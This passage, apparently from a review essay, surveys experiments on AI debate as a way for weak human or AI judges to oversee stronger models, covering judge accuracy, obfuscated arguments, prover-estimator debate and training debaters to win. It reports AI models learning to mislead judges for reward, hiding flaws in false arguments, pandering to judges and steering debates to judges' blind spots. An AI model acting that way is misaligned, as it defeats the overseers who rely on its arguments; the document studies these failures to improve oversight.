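When debaters can quote a story that the judge can't see, debate can easily help, because each genuine quotation tells the judge something new. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the benefit remains without that advantage. They used only AI judges and took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

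Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate clearly improved accuracy compared with judging alone, though judges who could read the article did better still. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a little or not at all.

The gains shrank because the debaters no longer had any facts to pass on, only reasoning that the judge had to be able to evaluate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the gains may also have shrunk because developers train AI models to answer questions directly, which leaves them unfamiliar with judging debates. Stronger debaters still made the judges more accurate, but by less than in the hidden-story experiments.

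The rise from 60% to 88% among human judges overstates what the contest contributed, because much of it came from judges learning what was in the story. The 10-point lead over consultancy is a better measure of what a rival advocate adds.

### Judges with beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their subject. People tend to have opinions about it already, whereas they rarely have any about a science-fiction story they haven't read. From 650 people, the researchers selected 34 who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the advocates had sources to cite.

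| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. The result for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but the abstract still presents it as a benefit. The final version of the study, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 points more than consultancy across the two subjects, so the difference was evidently smaller for climate.

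Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate, but they responded differently to consultants. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 61% of sceptics kept it, compared with 40% of mainstream judges. Perhaps people who distrust official sources are also slower to defer to a confident AI system. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because in a statistical model of debate and consultancy together, the estimate of how much more debate helped mainstream judges than sceptics was compatible with no difference.

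The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general beliefs about vaccines or masks evidently are a poor predictor of whether they can judge a narrow claim about antibodies. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about people whose beliefs lead them firmly to the wrong answer.

Debate improved judges' calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matched how often they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better).

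Someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate. If they had reported 70% confidence every time, which was about their actual accuracy, they would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident after both protocols, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

### Subjects few people know

Carro and colleagues looked at unfamiliar subjects instead. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things). Their 507 human judges were split across five experiments, so each comparison involves far fewer people. The main debate experiment had 92 judges and the consultancy experiment had 80. Each person judged only one session, which avoids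 a problem in the COVID-19 study, where the same 68 people gave hundreds of verdicts.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each debate, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn. The judge answered before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

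The debate judges started below 50%, the level expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made the false statements plausible and balanced the sample so that about half the judges held a false general belief about the subject. Their final score, 53 out of 92, was not far above guessing. Ninety-two people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate improves people's answers than that it makes those answers reliable.

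The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the two headline results suggest, because a significant gain in one group and no gain in the other do not show that the groups differ. By a rough calculation from the reported counts, final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24. The difference in how much accuracy changed is clearer, at about 19 points in debate's favor, with an interval from roughly 2 to 36, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve.

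One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The advocate for the false statement also had to defend a broader falsehood, that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Its opponent replied that Concorde had carried passengers.

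Carro and colleagues imposed this rule to keep the two advocates from drifting towards the same position, but it probably made lying harder. An advocate free to choose its position could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no outside experts checked them, so some verdicts they scored as wrong may be due to badly worded statements.

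In another experiment, 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, a judge who had read about American policy might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should have been able to work out the answer. The judges' accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate.

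Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. They may be right, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The confidence interval for the difference between the two experiments runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could be much smaller on related questions than on the original question.

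After debate, judges who were more confident were more often right. When the researchers pooled the judges from the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Someone relying on these judges could accept only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

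### Debate protects correct answers

A session can help a judge correct a wrong answer or keep a right one. The table separates these two effects, using counts calculated from the percentages reported in both studies. The COVID-19 counts are of sessions rather than people because each person judged several claims.

| Study and protocol | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
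|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges' mistakes. Almost all of its advantage came from judges who were right to begin with and stayed right. In the COVID-19 study, this was true whether judges had started with low, moderate or high confidence.

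Judges changed their answers in 26% of the COVID-19 debates and 37% of the consultancies. A rival could therefore have protected correct answers just by making judges more reluctant to change their minds. But that reluctance should also have affected judges who started out wrong, and they changed their minds almost as often in debates as in consultancies. A judge who starts out wrong hears the case for the right answer in only about half of consultancies but in every debate, which seems to have roughly made up for also hearing the case against it.

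In both studies, judges who started out wrong switched answers under debate about three times as often as judges who started out right. This is some evidence of a truth advantage, but not proof, because people who start out right may know more about the subject. That would make them harder to talk out of their answers regardless of which side argues better.

The result also limits what we can expect from debate. In each study, more than half of the judges who started out wrong were still wrong after hearing an advocate argue for the truth. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges with a false general belief about the subject improved from 20% to 44%, their largest gain, but were still less accurate than if they had guessed. The contests were also evenly matched, because both studies used copies of the same model on the two sides.

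### Three judges instead of one

If individual judges are unreliable, several of them might do better together. Carro and colleagues tested this using existing data from their experiment. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate, and counted the answer that at least two members had chosen as the group's answer. The members never met or voted as a group.

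The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted members' votes by confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy human judges reached in the study. Both gains were statistically significant.

These gains look larger than the gains for individuals, but that is mostly arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, then the majority is right with probability

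p² × (3 − 2p).

Under this formula, a majority vote amplifies individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. If each person's accuracy rises 13 points, from 45% to 58%, the majority's accuracy rises about 19 points, from about 43% to about 62%. The members of these groups gained 13 points individually, and the groups gained 19.4.

Voting turned a modest advantage for individuals into a somewhat larger one for the group, which is useful even though it did not make the debates any more informative. But voting would do harm on any question where most people are wrong after the debate.

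The case for weighting votes by confidence is weak. With equal votes, 31 of the 72 groups were right before the debate and 45 were right after it. Weighting raised these figures by two each, to 33 and 47, so the gain from debate was 14 groups either way.

Talking about the question did not clearly improve accuracy in two experiments. In one, people who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the other, each person exchanged arguments with two AI models that took opposite sides, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both experiments. Voting without discussion may have an advantage, because the voters can't persuade one another of a wrong answer.

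### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, most of which could already answer many of the questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Three small open models also became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B dropped the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

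The researchers then told some models to start from a true or a false general belief, to imitate people with different views. Under these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% but left the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 roughly unchanged. Claude became slightly more accurate when it started from a true belief and slightly less accurate when it started from a false one. A model told to hold a belief may just be following the instruction, so it may not resist persuasion the way a person would.

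Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in seven-member panels that mixed models and personas.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. When they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Without those details, it scored 69.8%. Whether debate helps an AI judge seems to depend on how the judge's abilities compare with the debaters', and results from one judge model are a poor guide to how another will perform.

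### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In all these comparisons, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, to match a debate. Kenton and colleagues describe this setup as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which the person giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They also say it is probably a "weak baseline".

People would soon stop using an adviser that was wrong half the time. This matters a great deal, because in the COVID-19 study a correct consultant left judges 83.9% accurate and an incorrect one left them 37.4% accurate. If the consultant is right in a share r of cases, and judges respond in the same way, then

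accuracy after consultancy = r × 83.9% + (1 − r) × 37.4%.

Judges would be as accurate after consultancy as after debate (70.1%) if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. Adding a rival lowered judges' accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the consultant would have been right and raised it by about 33 points when the consultant would have been wrong. On these figures, people should prefer debate if the lone adviser is wrong more than about 30% of the time. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, accuracy after consultancy is 79%, about 9 points higher than after debate.

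The calculation is only a rough guide, because people who know that an adviser is usually right will trust it more, including when it is wrong. An adviser that picks its own answers will also probably make its mistakes on questions where the false answer is unusually plausible.

Kenton and colleagues tested consultants that chose which answer to defend. The AI judges believed them about equally often whether they had chosen correctly or not, so the judges' accuracy depended mostly on the consultant's. In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one of the researchers reported fixing an error in how the code had picked the consultant's answer. After the fix, weak judges with a strong consultant were roughly as accurate as the consultant answering alone. The judges therefore added almost nothing, though the outcome is still good if the consultant is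 both honest and knowledgeable.

When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, AI judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept an incorrect one. This is the same trade-off as in the COVID-19 figures.

The right comparison depends on what debate is for. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions should compare debate with a single good chatbot. In that case, adding a second chatbot to argue the other side may do harm by giving people reasons to doubt true answers. But people supervising an AI system that might be misleading them can't assume that it is usually right or that its mistakes are unintentional. For them, judges' accuracy when the adviser is wrong matters more than their average accuracy.

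These studies also don't compare debate with a single AI system that sets out the best case for each answer without taking a side. If judges did as well with that system as after a debate, the benefit would come from hearing both cases rather than from the rivalry between advocates.

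## How can the better arguer beat the side that is right?

Most of the debates described so far set an AI model against a copy of itself, so neither side had a lasting lead in skill. Rival advocates from different companies won't be so well matched. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show why this matters. Suppose the correct side wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − s))),

where t is the truth advantage and s is the opponent's lead in skill. (This is the Elo formula in different units, with 1 unit here equal to about 174 Elo points.) If t is 1 and the two sides are equally skilled, the judge is right 73% of the time. If the opponent leads by 1, the lead cancels the truth advantage and accuracy drops to 50%. If the opponent leads by 2, accuracy is 27%, and the judge would do better to toss a coin.

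Unequal skill lowers the judge's accuracy even when it favours neither side on average. Suppose one advocate always leads by 2 in skill and is equally likely to argue the correct or the incorrect side. The judge is right 95% of the time when the stronger advocate has the correct side and 27% when it has the incorrect side. The average is 61%, well below the 73% for equal opponents. The correct side already wins most evenly matched debates, so a lead can raise its chances much less than an opponent's lead can lower them. With a very large lead, the average falls to 50%, because the stronger advocate always wins and has the correct side half the time.

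Even copies of the same model can argue well in one debate and badly in the next. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and attributed most of the mistakes to poor arguing by the correct side, usually a bad choice of quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, the honest side could have used the story's evidence better in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Both research teams knew the right answer when they classified the mistakes, which probably made missed opportunities easier to spot.

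The illustration uses a fixed value of t, but the truth advantage depends on whether anyone can find the flaw in a false argument and whether the judge responds to it.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Sometimes an honest debater knows that the opponent's argument has a flaw but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two primes. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption depends on that difficulty.

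Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The search only needs to go up to the number's square root, so there is one factor to find. Bob has to dispute one of the ranges, and he can only guess which one contains it. Alice then halves the range he chose, and they repeat the process. After ten halvings, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor is 1 in 1,024. In almost every debate, the judge checks the final range, finds no factor and declares Alice the winner, although both debaters know she is wrong.

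Alice can do this without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, she can pick a statement A that neither side can settle, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false, because F is false. If A is false, then "if A, then F" is true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. Bob can't tell which one to attack, and Alice can split either of them again in the same way.

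The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. In experiments published in 2020, people debating physics problems could build long arguments with hard-to-find flaws for wrong answers, and the honest arguments were often just as long and complicated.

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that the judge could check, as in the doubly-efficient debates of 2023. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part of the code works. Debate was supposed to reduce the work by examining only the disputed part, and this remedy loses much of that benefit.

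In the newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true instead of picking one to attack. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his figure is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains if she got the direction right and loses if she got it wrong, by an amount that depends on how far off Bob's figure was. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.

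Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably beat, using not much more computation than she does. This works only if Alice splits each claim into only a few parts, because their upper bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with every extra part.

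A dishonest Bob can use the same move against an honest argument. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still give each part a 90% chance of being true and insist that exactly one is false. He is only slightly wrong about each part but completely wrong about the conclusion. To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an argument as ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For the ten-part argument, ρ is 10.

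An argument from overlapping evidence is more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 trials find that a drug works. A critic would have to overturn 15 of those 60 to remove the majority. If each of the 60 has a 1% chance of being fatally flawed, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, however the flaws are connected, so ρ is 4.

An honest Alice who can answer every part of her own argument is guaranteed an average score of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With a depth of five and a maximum reward of 1 per round, that minimum is about 1/4,000 for an argument like the drug trials and 1/1,000,000 for one like the ten-part chain. Her actual score may be higher, but rewards that small would be hard to distinguish from noise in training. If Alice's only argument is less stable than the protocol is set up to allow, she can lose even though her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues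 accept this in order to reject false claims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defends the condition by saying that we should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many rough human judgements. That seems reasonable for the subjective, loosely defined tasks that the paper gives as a reason for wanting debate. It is harder to accept in mathematics, where a proof can depend on every step. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability in a way that made the proof fail, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

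Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models to play this game. They used small open Llama models with 1 billion parameters, then 3 billion and 8 billion. The models debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, with larger models from OpenAI and Google standing in for the human judge. Neither player learned its role. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept answering about 50% even though it had the passage.

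Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the theory, but they argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale. The experiment is too weak to show that. Models that can't break a claim into relevant parts aren't really playing the game the theory describes. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They sensibly suggest getting each skill, splitting claims and estimating probabilities, to work on its own before training the models against each other.

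Other debate experiments provide little evidence about obfuscation either. Irving considers them too underpowered in various ways to detect it. The debates with human judges in the previous section were mostly short, and a few turns of 100 words leave little room for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the judge answers the final, small question correctly. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, because neither side can plan around them and asking several times averages them out. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly but always misreads one kind of statistical evidence. If an advocate can turn every debate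 into an argument about that kind of evidence, the judge's accuracy on other questions won't prevent wrong decisions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, and had them research the answers online. Afterwards, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. An advocate might benefit from the same tendency if the judge sees its answer first.

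The rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested in debates about detective stories also exploit predictable mistakes. Their effect of 8.6 points is about the same as that of a skill lead of a third of a unit in the illustration, which would lower accuracy from 73% to about 66%. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used the trick. Those judges were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% against 63%). Noticing a trick may help people resist it, but people who already doubted an argument may also have been more likely to call it biased.

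In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving proposed a rule for debates in which the judge makes few mistakes, but nobody knows on which questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a small share of all possible questions, say 1%, and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular 1% of questions. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

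The weak point is deciding which questions to measure the 1% over. Trained debaters may end up asking the judge strange questions, and the judge could be wrong about most of those while being wrong about less than 1% of ordinary ones. A commenter on the post added that nobody can measure a judge's error rate on questions whose answers are unknown. The commenter also argued that, since any one topic is a tiny fraction of all possible questions, Bob could use his allowance to overwrite every answer that bears on it, which would defeat Alice even when she is right. One reply suggested increasing the allowance until it starts to block useful work, then reducing it slightly. This would give a workable number, but it wouldn't show that the number is safe.

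Voudouris suggests using a jury as a partial remedy. By the previous section's formula for majority votes, three jurors who make mistakes independently reach the right verdict 64.8% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A larger jury strengthens both effects, and with eleven jurors the figures are about 75% and 25%.

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, most of the human judges were right after the debate, so voting helped them. But if an advocate can move the debate to a subject on which most people are wrong, each added judge helps that advocate.

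The jurors also have to make different mistakes. If all three are right 60% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time too. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct, and formed every possible jury of three from the best five. The best jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Human jurors with different politics and professions may avoid some shared errors, but they would probably still share one as common as growing more confident in an answer they have already seen.

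### Objections that the judge doesn't check

An honest debater can find the flaw in its opponent's argument, explain it clearly and still lose. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. Only one of these mistakes happened because the honest side argued poorly. The other 11 came from the judge's own logical errors, and the honest side had often identified the flaw.

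Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when judges make good use of an objection. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, a form of consultancy, had no critic.

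The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. This score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
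|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings with clear gains, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge nearly always did its own checking. For example, the critic might offer an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could test it. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically clear.

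In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when there was a critic. The judge summarised the critic's disagreement as one more opinion instead of testing whether it was correct. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic has something to add and the judge verifies it.

That is plausible, but five pairings can't show that both conditions are necessary, because in each pairing either both held or both failed. A critic that is no better than the judge may have little to offer even a judge who checks everything. The judges who benefited also finished within 3 points of the critic's own score, which they could have matched by adopting its verdict. A review of the transcripts provides the evidence that they did more than adopt the verdict.

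Adopting the critic's verdict works well if the critic is honest and competent. These critics were free to agree with a correct solution, and their mistakes were mostly approving wrong solutions, not inventing flaws in correct ones. But an advocate assigned to attack a correct answer has to find fault with it. If the judge accepts both sides' claims without checking them, an invented flaw counts as much as a real one, and the side that is right loses most of its advantage.

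Critics rarely invented flaws, which may also explain why the rebuttals made little difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single critique could replace a full debate with fewer resources. But rebuttals let the other side expose an invented flaw, so dropping them would be risky when the critic has a reason to make flaws up.

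Human judges may also do better when they concentrate on evidence they can assess. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive. But the study used only four stories, and the physical evidence in them may simply have pointed to the culprit.

### Speaking order, audience and belief

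Debate rules can favour one side by accident. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate 145 subjective questions, drawn mainly from collections of moral dilemmas, with a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. It could respond to what the first had written, and nobody could respond to its final statement. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage and lets researchers swap the order in which the judge reads the arguments.

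The first speaker may have an advantage with human judges. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the correct side always went first in two of the four stories and always went second in the other two. The second pair may have been harder to solve, so the 22-point gap does not isolate the effect of order.

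An advocate may also try to win by saying what suits the judge. In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues worked out which side of each question a model favoured by asking it five times and then rewording the question. They dropped questions on which any model's answer changed with the wording. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let the model choose which side to defend. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge rather than the one they had favoured.

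This is a problem for Irving and colleagues' original design, in which each debater picks its own answer. If both pick the answer that the judge already likes, neither has a reason to challenge it, so the judge never hears the case against it. But the study doesn't show that pandering works, because the judge that decided the debates was told to be objective and did not play the character described to the debaters.

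Encouragingly, the models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. If models' beliefs are usually true, this would give the true side an advantage even when someone else assigns the sides. Human persuaders in the quiz experiments described earlier were also less persuasive when arguing for false answers they had rejected themselves, although GPT-5 seemed less affected.

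Carro and colleagues say the result supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no correct answers, so the study measured the advantage of arguing for what a model believes rather than for what is true. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The judge was also a language model, probably trained on much of the same text as the debaters, and telling it to be objective would not have removed its own leanings. If it tended to share the debaters' beliefs, arguments for those beliefs would have won more often even if they were no more convincing. This advantage would apply to the models' shared mistakes as much as to their true beliefs.

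## What do AI advocates learn when they are trained to win?

Most of the advocates described so far were general-purpose models instructed to argue for one side. Developers could also train advocates on the results of their contests, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is a judge's verdict, training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, because the model gets no other information about which attempts were good.

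Suppose a share a of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

share accepted = a·s + (1 − a)·f.

Training can raise this share by making more answers correct (a higher a) or by making wrong answers more convincing (a higher f). For example, suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a judge accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 60% of all answers. If the model learns to make 90% of its wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept, the share rises to 92%. To get the same reward through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 84% of the time.

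### Winning without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a widely cited early test, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used automatic scores that imitated human raters to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. Training raised the share of the models' work that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

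Flaws in the training may explain much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. The software cut most of the stories so short that the model couldn't have known the answer, and the system that scored its answers wasn't given the story at all. A model in that position can only guess and then defend the guess. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the experiments, the model's accuracy rose along with its score. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and the original team replied that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. Still, the original experiment mostly shows what a model learns when it has little chance of succeeding honestly.

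Zhou (2026) created that situation on purpose in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each grade-school maths problem in a set. The same model then judged the answers without an answer key, and Zhou trained it to favour the kind it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct, which Zhou measured with an answer key, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou based the reward on the answer key instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation.

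Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the gap could have reached about 80 points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time on a similar test, and the gap was only 9 points. Training on a judge's verdicts is therefore most dangerous for tasks near the limit of what a model can do, which are also the tasks people most need help judging.

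The training made the model's wrong answers more convincing to other models too. A larger Qwen model accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the training and 77% after it. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, went from accepting 44% of the wrong answers to 55%. Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse, since the model learned to write answers that all three judges would accept. Juries whose members share the same mistakes have this weakness too, but here the training rewarded the model for exploiting those mistakes.

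Persuasive skill can also carry over from one listener to another. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained on games based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory learned to persuade AI listeners about as well as much larger models could. The training also made it more persuasive with other AI listeners.

Zhou found a remedy that works for some judges. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1% of the wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first, it still accepted 72%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, the smallest judge usually got the answer wrong, and committing first made its verdicts slightly worse. The remedy is therefore least useful to judges that can't solve the problem themselves, and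 those are the judges that debate is supposed to help.

### Adding an opponent

Khan and colleagues had found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but the researchers selected persuasive arguments instead of training the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether the result also holds when debaters are trained, using the same kind of debate about a hidden story. A small Llama model debated copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two speeches, the software played out the rest of the debate from each, and the training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted to imitate human verdicts.

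Training made the debaters better at winning, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers also trained consultants, the judge sided with them about 50% of the time, up from 36% before the training, but was no more accurate.

Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters who did best with the training judge also did best with a different AI judge. For consultants, success with one judge was a much poorer guide to success with the other. This suggests that the debaters had learned to give better evidence and that the consultants had partly learned what the training judge liked.

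Arnesen and colleagues also asked what the judge gains from a debate, by showing it consultants' speeches in different combinations.

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case, for either answer | 68% |
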